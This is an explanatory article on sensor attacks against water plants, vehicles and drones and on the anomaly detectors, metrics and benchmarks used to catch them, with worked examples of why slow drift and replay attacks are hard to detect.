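# Detecting sensor attacks with models of normal behaviour, and the limits of adversarial training

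## What is a sensor attack, and what must a detector notice?

A sensor attack deliberately falsifies what a sensor measures or the reading it sends. Machines that act on their surroundings depend on these readings. A water plant opens and closes its valves according to tank levels, a drone stays upright by measuring its own rotation, and an airliner's warning system compares the aircraft's satellite position with a map of the terrain. An attacker who falsifies a reading can therefore change what the machine does without modifying its control software.

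One defence is a detector, a program that decides whether current readings are normal or warrant an alarm. A common design fits a model to normal data, meaning readings recorded while operators believed the system was free of attacks and faults. The detector raises an alarm when new readings differ too much from the model's predictions. It needs no examples of attacks, which are rare and which plant owners are reluctant to stage. But it can detect an attack only if the readings look different from normal operation, and that depends on how the attacker falsifies them.

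### From the physical quantity to the controller

In a water tank, for example, an ultrasonic sensor above the surface emits a pulse and times the echo. Its electronics convert that time into a water level, and a network carries the reading to a controller, a small industrial computer. The controller opens or closes the inlet valve to keep the level at the value the operators have set.

An attacker can interfere with the physical signal, for instance by using a second ultrasonic source to supply a false echo, or with the data link, by replacing the sensor's reading on its way to the controller. To interfere with the signal, the attacker needs equipment within reach of the sensor. Tampering with the link requires network access, but may let the attacker write any value. Message authentication protects only the link, so a sensor that has measured a forged echo still sends the wrong level with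 a valid signature.

Vehicles and aircraft can be attacked in more ways, because their sensors are exposed to any light, radio waves and sound that reach them. Satellite navigation (GNSS, which includes GPS) relies on faint signals from orbit. Jamming overwhelms these signals with noise, so the receiver can no longer determine its position. Spoofing sends plausible forged signals, from which the receiver computes a false position or time.

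LiDAR measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and an attacker can fool it in the same way by firing pulses timed to look like reflections. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes an early experiment in which researchers retransmitted a LiDAR's own signal from another position and made it detect two walls that weren't there. Radar is vulnerable to crafted radio waves. A sticker on a road sign or an image from a projector may be enough to fool a camera. Motion sensors contain tiny mechanical structures that vibrate in response to sound at the right frequency, and the electronics register this vibration as movement. In one test the paper cites, noise aimed at the gyroscopes brought down a drone.

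Attackers can also target a car's data link by intercepting and altering the traffic information that the car sends to a shared map server. This misleads every other vehicle that uses the map.

### The bias an attacker chooses

Most of these attacks fit one line of notation. Let y(t) be the reading the sensor would have delivered at time t without the attack, ordinary noise included. The controller receives

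y′(t) = y(t) + a(t),

where a(t) is a bias that the attacker chooses. Attacks differ in the shape of a(t).

With a sudden bias, a(t) jumps from zero to a fixed value. Suppose the operators have set the tank level to 800 mm and the attacker subtracts 200 mm from the reading. The reading drops to 600 mm within a second, faster than a tank of that size could drain, so a simple limit on the rate of change would catch the attack.

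A slow drift reaches the same bias in small steps. At 0.05 mm per second, the attacker needs a little over an hour to subtract 200 mm, and the sensor's noise hides each step. A similar attack in satellite spoofing is the "carry-off" attack, in which forged signals gradually overpower the genuine ones and then lead the receiver away.

The controller's response makes drift even harder to notice. As the falsified reading sinks, the controller lets in more water, and the reading returns to 800 mm while the true level climbs to 1,000 mm. An operator who watches only that reading would see nothing wrong. The signs of the attack are an inlet valve that has stayed open longer than usual or a flow meter that has measured too much water, so a detector usually examines many sensors together.

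In a replay attack, the attacker records readings during a quiet period and sends them again later, so that y′(t) = y(t − T) for some delay T. Every value is a real normal reading, including its noise, but it does not match what is happening now. For example, a pump starts and the reported level does not respond. Even a short delay can do damage without any false value. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, delayed the LiDAR stream in recorded driving data by one second. The software that combined LiDAR with camera images then missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead.

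Attacks on LiDAR scans and camera images need a different description, because a scan contains thousands of points and the attacker wants to create a false scene. The attacker adds a cluster of points in the shape of a car, or overwrites the reflections from a real car so that it disappears from the scan. Each false point may look normal on its own.

### From a false reading to physical harm

A false reading does no harm until some part of the machine acts on it. In a self-driving car, a reading passes through perception (what is around the car), localisation (where the car is), tracking and prediction of other road users, planning, and control of steering and brakes. Zhang and colleagues selected 121 papers for detailed study, most of them published between 2015 and 2025, and drew a graph for each attack. Each graph shows which errors lead to which others and under what conditions, including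 how precisely the attacker controls the error, how many consecutive frames it lasts, and how close to the car it appears. Two experts drew each graph separately and then reconciled their versions, so the graphs are careful judgements, not measurements.

The worked example is a ghost vehicle created by LiDAR spoofing. The ghost has to appear directly in front of a car to make it brake hard at once. Attackers can hardly achieve this with current equipment, because a nearby object returns a dense cloud of points, and spoofing anything within 5 metres of a modern sensor remains difficult. A moving ghost at medium range is more feasible. If the attacker sustains it over successive scans, the tracking software assigns it a path, the prediction software extends that path into the car's own lane, and the planning software commands hard braking, even though the attacker never placed the ghost directly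 in front of the car.

Other stages filter errors out. Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, smooths the paths of objects before predicting them and may skip prediction for an object that barely moves. One published attack relies on a small error about a parked car growing into a large prediction error, and it would probably fail against Apollo. Fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate, is a more general obstacle because the camera may still detect a pedestrian whom the attacker has erased from the LiDAR scan. Yet of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation that Zhang and colleagues tabulated, researchers had evaluated only 4 against a system with fusion. It remains unknown whether the other 55 would affect how the vehicle drives.

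Combining data from several sensors does not guarantee protection either. Shen and colleagues, whose work the review covers, timed their GPS spoofing for moments when the satellite position outweighs the car's other sensors. This shifted the estimated position far enough to take the car off the road. Their method starts with slight errors that grow, which get past the Kalman filter, the standard algorithm for weighing each new measurement against the position expected from previous ones. Small errors can also distort predictions of other vehicles' movements. When Zhang and colleagues shifted a car's estimated position by less than a metre in recorded data, the prediction software in one case forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car.

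These limits help the defender. An attack that works only in some frames, or lands a metre from where the attacker wanted it, leaves jumps and contradictions that a detector can find. An attacker who knows the detector will try to avoid leaving them.

### Spoofed positions in civil aviation

The best-documented sensor attacks outside the laboratory are on satellite navigation. Aviation Week's *Spoofing* explains that most of the forged signals are meant for drones and military aircraft in war zones, but they travel long distances and also reach airliners.

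The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) lists the consequences of satellite navigation interference in its July 2026 bulletin, *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations*. Aircraft have made turns that nobody commanded and shown the wrong time, and false "pull up" warnings from the terrain system have sometimes led crews to climb steeply without coordinating with air traffic control. Some aircraft lose satellite navigation for the rest of the flight. No cockpit alert distinguishes jamming from spoofing. Crews usually notice jamming immediately because the position disappears, but spoofing may leave a believable position on the display, so EASA considers it the greater safety risk.

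Interference affects many flights, though most counts combine jamming with spoofing. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Sweden jointly reported to the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation body, that 122,607 flights had interference between January and April 2025, according to Defence Matters. GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* reports that more than 27% of flights in the region were affected that April. Latvia's air traffic service still registered 379 cases in the first four months of 2026, only 5% fewer than a year before, according to BB.LV's *Latvia Reports Hundreds of GPS Interferences in the Sky* (2026).

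Figures for spoofing alone are patchier. OPSGROUP, an association of pilots, dispatchers and controllers, estimated in its *Technical Guide GPS Spoofing* (2024) that about 300 flights a day were spoofed in January 2024 and about 1,500 a day by that August. FlightSafety's *GNSS Interference* cites a US Federal Aviation Administration figure of 900 spoofing reports a day worldwide for June 2025. These figures do not establish a decline, because the earlier ones count flights and the later one counts reports.

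EASA (2026) maps the affected regions with what is in effect a simple detector. Aircraft broadcast a number from 0 to 11 that rates the quality of their own position, and the agency uses 7 as the threshold between good and bad. It treats poor values as a sign of jamming only if several aircraft in the same area broadcast them after sending good values for long enough earlier in the flight. It checks for spoofing separately, by looking for two successive positions that imply a physically impossible speed. One of its 2026 tables lists 43 flight information regions (the blocks into which authorities divide airspace) as affected within seven days.

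### Faults, rare events and attacks

Requiring several aircraft makes sense because a single poor value might come from a failing receiver. Every detector has this problem in some form. Suppose the level reading in the tank suddenly drops by 200 mm. The sensor may have a loose cable, which is a fault that makes the reading false without anyone intending it. A main may have burst, which is a rare but genuine event, so the reading is true and the operators need it urgently. Or someone may have falsified the number. A model of normal data is built without examples of any of these situations, and its anomaly score, which measures how abnormal the readings look, can be equally high for all of them.

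Other sensors sometimes help identify the cause of an alarm. A burst main changes pressures and flows on several channels, whereas a loose cable typically disturbs only one. But an attacker can imitate a loose cable, and one with access to enough channels can imitate a burst main. The alarm therefore shows only that something is unusual. Someone still has to find the cause, because disregarding the sensor is right after a fault or an attack but dangerous after a real burst.

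### How to count successes and errors

To compare detectors, researchers divide a recording into short time windows, mark those in which an attack was under way, and count alarms. Suppose a recording has 10,000 windows, 100 of them attacked:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked windows | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Normal windows | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of attacked windows that trigger an alarm (80 of 100, or 80%). The false-alarm rate is the share of normal windows that trigger one (99 of 9,900, or 1%). Precision is the share of alarms caused by real attacks (80 of 179, or about 45%).

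A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds harmless, but with one window per second it means some 860 false alarms a day. Precision also falls as attacks become rarer. If p is the share of attacked windows, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

precision = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F).

If 10 of the 10,000 windows are attacked instead of 100, the same detector has a precision of about 7%. Real plants go months or years without an attack, so precision in a test with many attacks is a poor estimate of precision in use.

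All of these numbers depend on the threshold, the anomaly score above which the detector raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but produces more false alarms. AUROC, which does not require choosing a threshold, is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two attacked windows score 0.9 and 0.4 and three normal ones score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the attacked window scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC is convenient for comparing models, but an operator has to pick one threshold, and AUROC does not show how many false alarms that threshold will produce.

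The table does not include time to detection, the interval between the start of an attack and the first alarm. A tank with 150 mm to spare that fills at 0.5 mm per second overflows after five minutes, but an alarm in the sixth minute still counts as a detection.

### Two water testbeds

Researchers who study industrial detectors often compute these measures on recordings from two testbeds in Singapore. SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a small working treatment plant with 51 sensors and actuators (the pumps and valves that carry out the controller's commands). WADI (Water Distribution) is a network of tanks and pipes with about 120 sensors and actuators. Each recording starts with days of normal operation, which a model can learn from, followed by days when researchers attacked the testbed and logged when each attack began and ended.

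The logs make the counting possible and also determine what counts as an error, because only the staged attacks are positives. If a pump wears or water demand changes between the normal days and the attack days, a detector's response to that change counts as a false alarm, even though the plant's behaviour really had changed.

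## How does a model trained on normal data flag a false reading?

The SWaT recording contains 36 attacks with a physical effect. That is very few to train a model on, and a model that learned to recognise them might miss a new attack that looked different.

*Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Identifying Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Moriano, Hespeler and colleagues, 2024) reviews 65 papers and sorts detectors by the labels they need. Supervised detectors train on labelled examples of both normal operation and attacks. Researchers often have to invent those attacks, which may not resemble real ones. Semi-supervised detectors train on normal data alone, so they may catch attacks that nobody has seen before. Much of the literature on industrial plants calls these detectors "unsupervised".

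The training data must contain no attacks, or the model will learn them as normal, and it must cover every legitimate way of running the plant. If the operators never cleaned a filter during the recording, the first cleaning afterwards may set off an alarm.

Detectors differ mainly in how they turn normal data into an anomaly score. Some forecast the next reading, some compress and rebuild the current ones, some mark out the region where normal readings lie, and some predict each sensor from the others. Many combine several of these methods.

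### Predicting the next reading

A single snapshot of the readings is often not enough to spot an attack. A tank level of 700 mm is normal, and so is an open inlet valve. But if the valve has been open for several minutes and no water is leaving the tank, the level should have risen. Eiteneuer and Niggemann (2018) therefore argue in *LSTM for Model-Based Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* that a model needs some memory of what the system has been doing.

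A recurrent neural network processes readings in time order and carries an internal state from each step to the next, which gives it a memory of earlier readings. The most common type in this field is the long short-term memory (LSTM) network, in which learned gates control how much of the old state is kept. During training, the network receives a stretch of a log of normal operation and predicts the next readings, and its weights are adjusted to reduce the error. In use, it forecasts readings continuously in the same way, and the detector compares each forecast with the reading that arrives.

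In *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), Jia, Wang and colleagues trained an LSTM this way on 496,800 records from SWaT's seven days of normal operation. The network takes the last 12 seconds of data and predicts all 51 sensor and actuator values for the next second. They chose 12 seconds because it is the longest delay in the plant's safety rules. One rule, for example, requires the inlet valve to be open 12 seconds after the tank level falls to 500 mm.

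A single residual is weak evidence, since noise and imperfect forecasts produce residuals all the time. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) method adds them up:

S[i] = max(0, S[i−1] + d[i] − c).

Here d[i] is the residual at step i. The method subtracts a fixed slack c at every step so that ordinary small errors do not accumulate. S starts at zero and cannot fall below it, and the detector raises an alarm when S exceeds the threshold.

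For example, a level sensor might have a slack of 0.5 mm, a threshold of 5 mm and, for simplicity, no noise. A constant residual of 2 mm adds 1.5 mm to S at each step, so S reaches 6 mm at the fourth step and triggers the alarm. A residual of 0.6 mm adds only 0.1 mm per step and triggers the alarm at the 51st step. A residual of 0.4 mm never triggers it, because the residual is smaller than the slack and S stays at zero however long the attack lasts. Since the formula only accumulates positive residuals, detectors run a second sum for negative ones.

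Goh and colleagues, who introduced this combination of LSTM and CUSUM for SWaT, tested it on the first of the plant's six stages. *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (Inoue, Yamagata and colleagues, 2017) reports that the method detected nine of ten attacks with four false alarms. This is a good result, but it comes from a small part of the plant and very few attacks.

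The worked example also favours the defender by holding the residual constant, as if the forecast stayed correct while the reading was wrong. The forecast depends on recent readings, which the attacker has already falsified. Suppose a network predicts that a steady level will equal the reading from a second ago. If an attacker lowers the reading by 0.05 mm per second, as in the slow drift described earlier, the residual is only 0.05 mm at each step. That is a tenth of the slack, so S stays at zero while the total bias grows to 200 mm. A real LSTM also receives valve positions and flows, which are inconsistent with the false level. But training may give these channels little weight, because the last reading is usually such a good guide to the next one.

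### Rebuilding the current readings

An autoencoder compares the readings with each other. Its encoder compresses them into a few numbers, from which its decoder estimates the original readings. The narrow middle of the network, or bottleneck, prevents it from copying its input, so it must rely on regularities in normal data. *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) applies both approaches to SWaT, with LSTM prediction for patterns over time and autoencoders for correlations between sensors.

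The anomaly score is usually the mean squared difference between the n readings x and their reconstructions x̂:

E = (1/n) Σ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)².

Two flow meters on the same pipe are enough to show why this can work. In normal operation, each reads between 1 and 9 litres per minute, and the two always nearly agree because the same water passes through both. An autoencoder with a single number in its bottleneck can store their average and output it twice. For normal readings of 8.1 and 7.9, it outputs 8 and 8, with a mean squared error of 0.01. If both meters read 8 and an attacker changes the second reading to 2, it outputs 5 and 5, and the error rises to 9. Both readings are still within the normal range, so checking each sensor separately would not detect the attack.

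Now suppose both meters read 50, a flow that has never occurred. The average is 50, so the autoencoder rebuilds the pair with zero error. The network has learned that the readings are equal but not how large they can be.

*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that every linear autoencoder has zero error on some inputs arbitrarily far from the training data, because the inputs it reconstructs perfectly form a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent that extends forever. Networks with the popular ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, can behave similarly. Beyond the edge of the training data, their units may stop switching on or off, which makes the network linear from there on. Sigmoid units help because they level off at extreme inputs, but a network built from them can still accurately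 reconstruct inputs that lie between two groups of normal data.

Bouman and Heskes also looked for such inputs in a network trained on images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7. They searched its two-number bottleneck for points with a low error and decoded them into images. One image resembled none of the three digits but had an error of 0.014, far below the 8.47 of the best-reconstructed training image. The failure did not appear with every choice of digits or every random starting point. In some runs, the problem regions vanished after one round of training and came back after the next. An operator with only normal data has no direct way to tell whether a particular network has the fault, so Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for such inputs before relying on a network.

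Making the bottleneck narrower does not solve the problem, because the autoencoder can then fail to reproduce normal readings. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) describes both failures geometrically. For example, if a plant's two pumps take turns and never run together, their flows plotted against each other always lie on one of two axes. A linear autoencoder with one number in its bottleneck can reproduce at most one axis, so it raises false alarms whenever the other pump runs. With two numbers, it reproduces both axes, but also every point between them, including the abnormal case where both pumps run at once.

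A nonlinear network could learn just the two axes. However, ordinary training rewards it for rebuilding normal readings well but does not penalise it for rebuilding other readings. Yamaç and colleagues therefore add a penalty based on deliberately disturbed copies of normal data, a method related to adversarial training.

Sometimes normal and abnormal inputs are too similar for reconstruction error to separate them. Choi, Park and colleagues (2023), in *A Subspace Projection Approach to Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection*, trained autoencoders on six categories of small photographs and used four other categories as anomalies. With 32 numbers in the bottleneck, a standard model had the same average error, 0.063, on both groups, and its AUROC was 0.515, barely above chance. With 1,024 numbers, the AUROC was 0.588. When they measured the error only in the directions where the network rebuilds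 its training data most accurately, the AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.60 for every bottleneck size. These figures do not apply to plants, because photographs vary far more than the flows in a pipe, but they show that an autoencoder can rebuild unfamiliar inputs about as well as familiar ones.

### Boundaries and probabilities

A one-class detector draws a boundary around the normal data and raises an alarm for anything outside it. The best-known example is the one-class support vector machine (SVM), which compares windows of readings by similarity and fits a boundary that encloses most of the training windows. One setting controls how many training windows it may leave outside. A simpler related method measures the distance from a new reading to the nearest one in the training data.

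A density model estimates how probable each reading is and treats improbable ones as anomalies. It can therefore account for how predictable the plant is at the moment. Suppose the level forecast is wrong by 2 mm. If forecast errors currently have a standard deviation of 0.5 mm, that is four standard deviations and very suspicious. If a pump is starting and the standard deviation is 5 mm, the same error is unremarkable. A fixed threshold on the forecast error would treat both cases alike.

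Inoue and colleagues compared the two approaches on SWaT. Their density model, an LSTM, outputs a probability for each position of a valve or pump and a mean and variance for each sensor. The anomaly score is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities of the observed values, so one very improbable value or many slightly improbable ones can raise it. Their one-class SVM judged windows of four consecutive log entries.

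Overall, the density model had a precision of 98% and a detection rate of 68%, against 93% and 70% for the SVM. Both had an F1 score of 0.80. F1 is a common way to combine precision P and detection rate R, calculated as 2PR/(P + R). The comparison is approximate because Inoue and colleagues counted single log entries for one model and windows for the other. Training took about two weeks for the density model and 30 minutes for the SVM.

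The detection rates for individual attacks give a very different picture:

| What the attacker did | Density model | One-class SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Set a flow reading to 0 | 98% | 100% |
| Raised a tank level reading above its highest alarm limit | 0% | 89% |
| Set a flow reading to 0.5 and a chemical reading to 140 mV | 94% | 0% |
| Raised a tank level reading by 1 mm per second | 0% | 0% |
| Lowered another tank level reading by 0.5 mm per second | 0% | 36% |
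| Kept a valve from opening | 0% | 0% |

The density model detected nothing in 23 of the 36 attacks, and the SVM detected nothing in 16. The overall detection rates are much higher because they count time, so a few long attacks that a model detects well can outweigh many short ones that it misses. The models did best when an attacker froze a sensor at an abnormal value. Both missed the drifts of 1 mm per second, as expected given the weakness of short-term forecasts. More surprisingly, the density model missed a level above the highest alarm limit, which a simple limit on that sensor would have caught.

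Even these results somewhat overstate how well the models would detect attacks in live operation. Inoue and colleagues used the attack recording to tune both models. They also scaled the SVM's test data by its own average and spread over the four days, which a live detector could not do because it would not yet have all the readings. Scaling by the training data instead gave F1 scores of only 0.2 to 0.3 in a preliminary search.

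### Predicting each sensor from the others

A model can catch slow drift by predicting a sensor's reading from other sensors instead of from its own past readings. Suppose the tank has a pressure gauge at the bottom as well as the ultrasonic level sensor at the top. In the earlier drift attack, the reported level stayed at 800 mm while the true level rose to 1,000 mm. The pressure would also rise, from about 7.8 to 9.8 kilopascals, and a model that had learned how pressure relates to level would predict a level of 1,000 mm. The residual would be the full 200 mm, however slowly the attacker introduced the drift.

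Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2018), in *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, turn this into a general design. For each sensor s they train a model fₛ that predicts its reading yₛ from the readings of all the other sensors, y₋ₛ. The detector raises an alarm if

|fₛ(y₋ₛ) − yₛ| > τₛ,

where τₛ is the threshold for that sensor. The model can be a linear formula, a neural network or the average of the two. An attacker who changes one reading also changes the predictions for the sensors that depend on it, so a false level can make an honest pressure gauge look wrong. This makes attacks harder to hide, but also harder to trace to the right sensor. And if the attacker controls both the level sensor and the pressure gauge, their readings can agree on a false level.

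A large plant has too many sensors for engineers to specify every relationship between them by hand. Graph networks represent sensors as points and their relationships as connections between those points. For example, Deng and Hooi's Graph Deviation Network (GDN) forecasts each sensor's reading from the sensors connected to it, using learned weights for each connection, and computes an anomaly score from the forecast errors.

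Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, compute similar weights between moments, so they can use any part of a window of readings. TranAD uses a transformer to rebuild the window. Anomaly Transformer does too, but it also compares how strongly each moment is linked to its immediate neighbours and to the rest of the window, on the assumption that an anomaly resembles little beyond the moments right next to it.

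### Do the complex models detect more?

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest model of relations between sensors, and it is much older than these networks. It finds the directions in which normal readings vary most. For the two flow meters, the main direction is the diagonal on which both readings are equal. The detector keeps a fixed number of directions, projects each new set of readings onto them, and uses the difference between the readings and their projection as the error. This is equivalent to a linear autoencoder, so PCA also fails to flag pairs such as (50, 50).

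Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared PCA with published deep-learning detectors and some even simpler rules. The table shows a selection of their F1 scores on SWaT and on WADI with all 127 channels:

| Method | SWaT | WADI |
|---|---|---|
| PCA error | 0.833 | 0.501 |
| Basic graph layer with LSTM | 0.829 | 0.439 |
| GDN | 0.810 | 0.347 |
| TranAD | 0.799 | 0.340 |
| Distance to the nearest training reading | 0.782 | 0.281 |
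| Overall size of the readings | 0.782 | 0.281 |
| Anomaly Transformer | 0.765 | 0.209 |
| Any sensor outside its normal range | 0.231 | 0.101 |
| Random alarms | 0.218 | 0.101 |

PCA scored highest on both testbeds. "Overall size", the square root of the sum of the squared readings after scaling, uses no learned model but still beat Anomaly Transformer. Sarfraz and colleagues also trained linear models to imitate the outputs of the complex ones. The imitation of GDN scored 0.808 on SWaT, and GDN itself scored 0.810, so any nonlinear patterns GDN had learned added almost nothing to detection there.

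The extra complexity was not worthwhile on these recordings, but PCA may still not be good enough for a plant. Each method used the threshold that gave its best F1 score on the test data, which inflates all the scores, and even with that advantage 0.501 on WADI is poor. Sarfraz and colleagues consider SWaT too flawed to keep using as a benchmark.

The recordings may also contain few attacks that require a model of the relations between channels. *Anomalies in Multivariate Time Series Benchmarks Are Mostly Univariate* (2026) claims in its title that most of the anomalies show up in a single channel. If so, the recordings barely test the main advantage of GDN and similar models.

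Simple methods also do well on other datasets. *No Scale Left Behind* (2026) describes TSB-AD, a benchmark of 1,070 curated recordings from many fields, with separate lists for tuning and final evaluation. *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026) reports that a version of PCA that works on short stretches of a recording performs best on this benchmark.

The newest candidates are foundation models for time series, large networks that developers train on recordings from many fields so that users can apply them to a new plant without further training. Uray, Messineo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, tested Google's TimesFM on SWaT. They fed its internal representations of the readings to a standard outlier detector, which they trained on normal data. The F1 score was 0.480, below the 0.833 for PCA and even the 0.782 for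 the overall size of the readings.

They also used TimesFM as a forecaster. Its error shot up when an attack began, fell to almost nothing while the attack continued, and rose again when it ended. TimesFM forecasts from the last 100 readings, so once all of these come from the attack, it predicts the falsified pattern as accurately as it would a normal one. PCA compares every reading with the same description of normal operation, so a lasting anomaly still counts as abnormal. Good forecasting can therefore make a detector worse, although the peaks in error might help to find when an attack started.

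This was one model on one testbed, and Uray and colleagues point to ChronosAD, a detector built on another foundation model, Chronos, which reportedly did well on many datasets. But *Normality Constraint Learning* (2026) compares Chronos without adaptation to a trivial rule that scores each reading by its squared difference from the previous one. Across 361 recordings, Chronos did better in only 26% of the direct comparisons. Adapting it to normal data from the monitored system improved its results substantially, although simple rules still did better on some recordings. So even a model with very broad prior training seems to need normal data from the system it protects.

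No design works best everywhere, and *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (2026) notes that the surveys it cites all agree on this. For a new plant, PCA and a few simple limits are a sensible starting point, and a more complex model is justified only if it detects something they miss.

### Setting the threshold

Each of these designs needs a threshold. The standard way to choose it is to train the model on part of the normal data and compute scores on the rest. Scores on the training data would be misleadingly low because the model has adjusted to those readings, so a threshold based on them would cause too many false alarms.

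One day of held-out data at one reading per second gives 86,400 scores. If the operators accept a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, they choose a threshold that 86 of those scores exceed. They should then expect about 86 seconds of false alarms a day, possibly bunched into a few episodes, as long as the plant keeps behaving as it did that day. One day is not enough to set a threshold for one false alarm a month, because events that rare may not occur in it. SWaT has only seven days of normal data for both training and setting the threshold.

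False alarms also become more frequent as the number of sensors grows. If each of 51 sensors has its own threshold with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and their errors are independent, at least one triggers a false alarm in about 5% of seconds.

Held-out normal data can determine the false-alarm rate but not the detection rate. For example, Inoue and colleagues used the last normal day to decide how long to train their density model. Prediction error on that day was lowest after about 13 passes through the training data, but the model from that point did far worse on the attacks than other versions.

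Many researchers avoid this difficulty by using recorded attacks to set the threshold. Jia and colleagues compared each sensor's CUSUM values with the attack labels and set the threshold at the lowest peak that coincided with an attack. A plant that has never recorded an attack cannot do this.

In the CUSUM example, making the detector less sensitive can delay an alarm or prevent it entirely. Raising the threshold from 5 to 10 mm delays the alarm for a 2 mm residual from the fourth step to the seventh. Raising the slack from 0.5 to 2.5 mm prevents the alarm. The threshold mostly affects how long an attack can go unnoticed, and the slack determines how large a constant error can stay hidden indefinitely.

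In Ghafouri and colleagues' design, the threshold limits how far an attacker can falsify a reading without raising an alarm. If the level sensor may differ from its prediction by 20 mm, an attacker who controls only that sensor can falsify its reading by roughly 20 mm. An error of that size may be harmless in a large tank but dangerous in a small one. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore lower the threshold for sensors where an undetected attack would do the most damage and raise it where an attack would do the least, so that the total number of false alarms stays close to its original level.

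## How are false readings detected on vehicles and drones?

Detectors for position and motion usually start from equations of motion, and some use a learned model for whatever the equations leave out. A car cannot jump sideways, for example, and the distance it covers in the next tenth of a second depends almost entirely on its present speed. Normal readings are harder to learn for a moving machine than for a water plant, which spends most of its time in a few operating states. A car's position, heading and speed change constantly, and each LiDAR scan may show a new scene.

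### Predicting motion with a Kalman filter

The equations describe the vehicle by its state x, a list of numbers such as position, speed and heading. With u for the commands to the motors and steering, and y for the sensor readings, the standard linear form is

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + D u(t).

The first line gives the next state, and the second gives the expected sensor readings in a given state. Engineers derive the matrices A, B, C and D from mechanics or fit them to recordings of the vehicle.

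A Kalman filter uses these equations in two steps. It predicts the next state and then corrects the prediction with the new measurement. For a single quantity, the size of the correction depends on the Kalman gain

K = P / (P + R),

where P is the variance of the prediction's error and R is the variance of the measurement's error.

Suppose the filter predicts that a drone is 101 m along its route, with a variance of 1 m², and the GPS reading is 103 m, with a variance of 3 m². The gain is a quarter, so the filter moves its estimate a quarter of the way towards the reading, to 101.5 m. The detector tests the residual, which is the 2 m difference between the reading and the prediction. In normal flight the residual has a variance of P + R = 4 m² and a standard deviation of 2 m, so this reading is normal. A reading of 111 m would be five standard deviations from the prediction and should raise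 an alarm.

An attacker can exploit the correction step by increasing the bias gradually. If the bias grows by 0.1 m with each reading and the gain stays at a quarter, the residual settles at only 0.4 m, because every correction moves the estimate towards the false readings. At ten readings a second, the estimate is almost 10 m wrong after ten seconds. A CUSUM test with a slack below 0.4 m would detect this, but such a small slack is only practical if the filter's ordinary errors are small too.

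False readings often go undetected in a sharp turn. Vehicles usually use the extended Kalman filter (EKF), which handles curved motion by treating each short step as a straight line. This works well when the vehicle changes direction slowly, but badly when it swerves, stops or starts.

### Learning what the filter gets wrong

In *AVMON*, Abdo, Bin Malek and colleagues (2024) combine a filter, a neural network and a change detector to reduce these errors. They first fit the equations of motion to recordings of the vehicle. The filter also needs estimates of the noise in the motion and in the measurements, and poor estimates make it rely too much on either the predicted motion or the measurements. A genetic algorithm searches for better estimates by starting with many candidates, keeping those that predict the recordings best and recombining them. Both steps happen before the vehicle goes into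 use.

The neural network is the learned correction. It has three hidden layers, takes readings such as position and orientation, and predicts how far the filter's forecast will miss the next measurement. The detector then examines only what remains:

r = measured value − filter's prediction − network's predicted error.

For example, suppose the filter predicts a position of 50.0 m in a bend and the sensor reports 51.2 m. If the network has learned that the filter underestimates the position by about 1.1 m in such bends, the residual is 0.1 m. On a straight road, where the network predicts no error, the same reading leaves a residual of 1.2 m. The network can also learn the effects of wind or rain if the training recordings include them.

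Even an accurate model produces brief errors, for instance when the controller overshoots after a sudden manoeuvre. AVMON therefore computes its anomaly score from how the residuals change over time, rather than from a single residual. It tracks them with a running statistical model that gives recent values more weight. A brief error should have little effect on the score, but a lasting change pushes it over the alarm threshold. The statistical model has no fixed time window, so an attacker cannot split an attack between two windows.

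Abdo and colleagues tested AVMON on a radio-controlled model car, in the driving simulator CARLA, and on a drone's real flight controller connected to a simulated aircraft. In every case they wrote false values into the data between the sensors and the control software, without transmitting any forged radio signals. The table shows how far the predicted position was from the true one, in metres:

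| Model | Closed loop, average | Closed loop, maximum | Straight track, average | Straight track, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EKF | 1.77 | 8.92 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| EKF with tuned settings | 1.06 | 6.46 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Tuned EKF with neural network | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

On the straight track, the plain filter was already accurate to within 16 cm. On the closed loop, tuning improved accuracy somewhat, but most of the improvement came from the network.

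### Comparisons with SAVIOR and PID-Piper

SAVIOR, a detector from 2020, combines an EKF with CUSUM and has no learned correction. Abdo and colleagues compared how often its predictions and AVMON's were accurate on the drone. On slow, gentle routes, AVMON was accurate 100% of the time and SAVIOR 98.3%. On fast routes with sharp turns, AVMON fell to 98.8% and SAVIOR to 89.2%.

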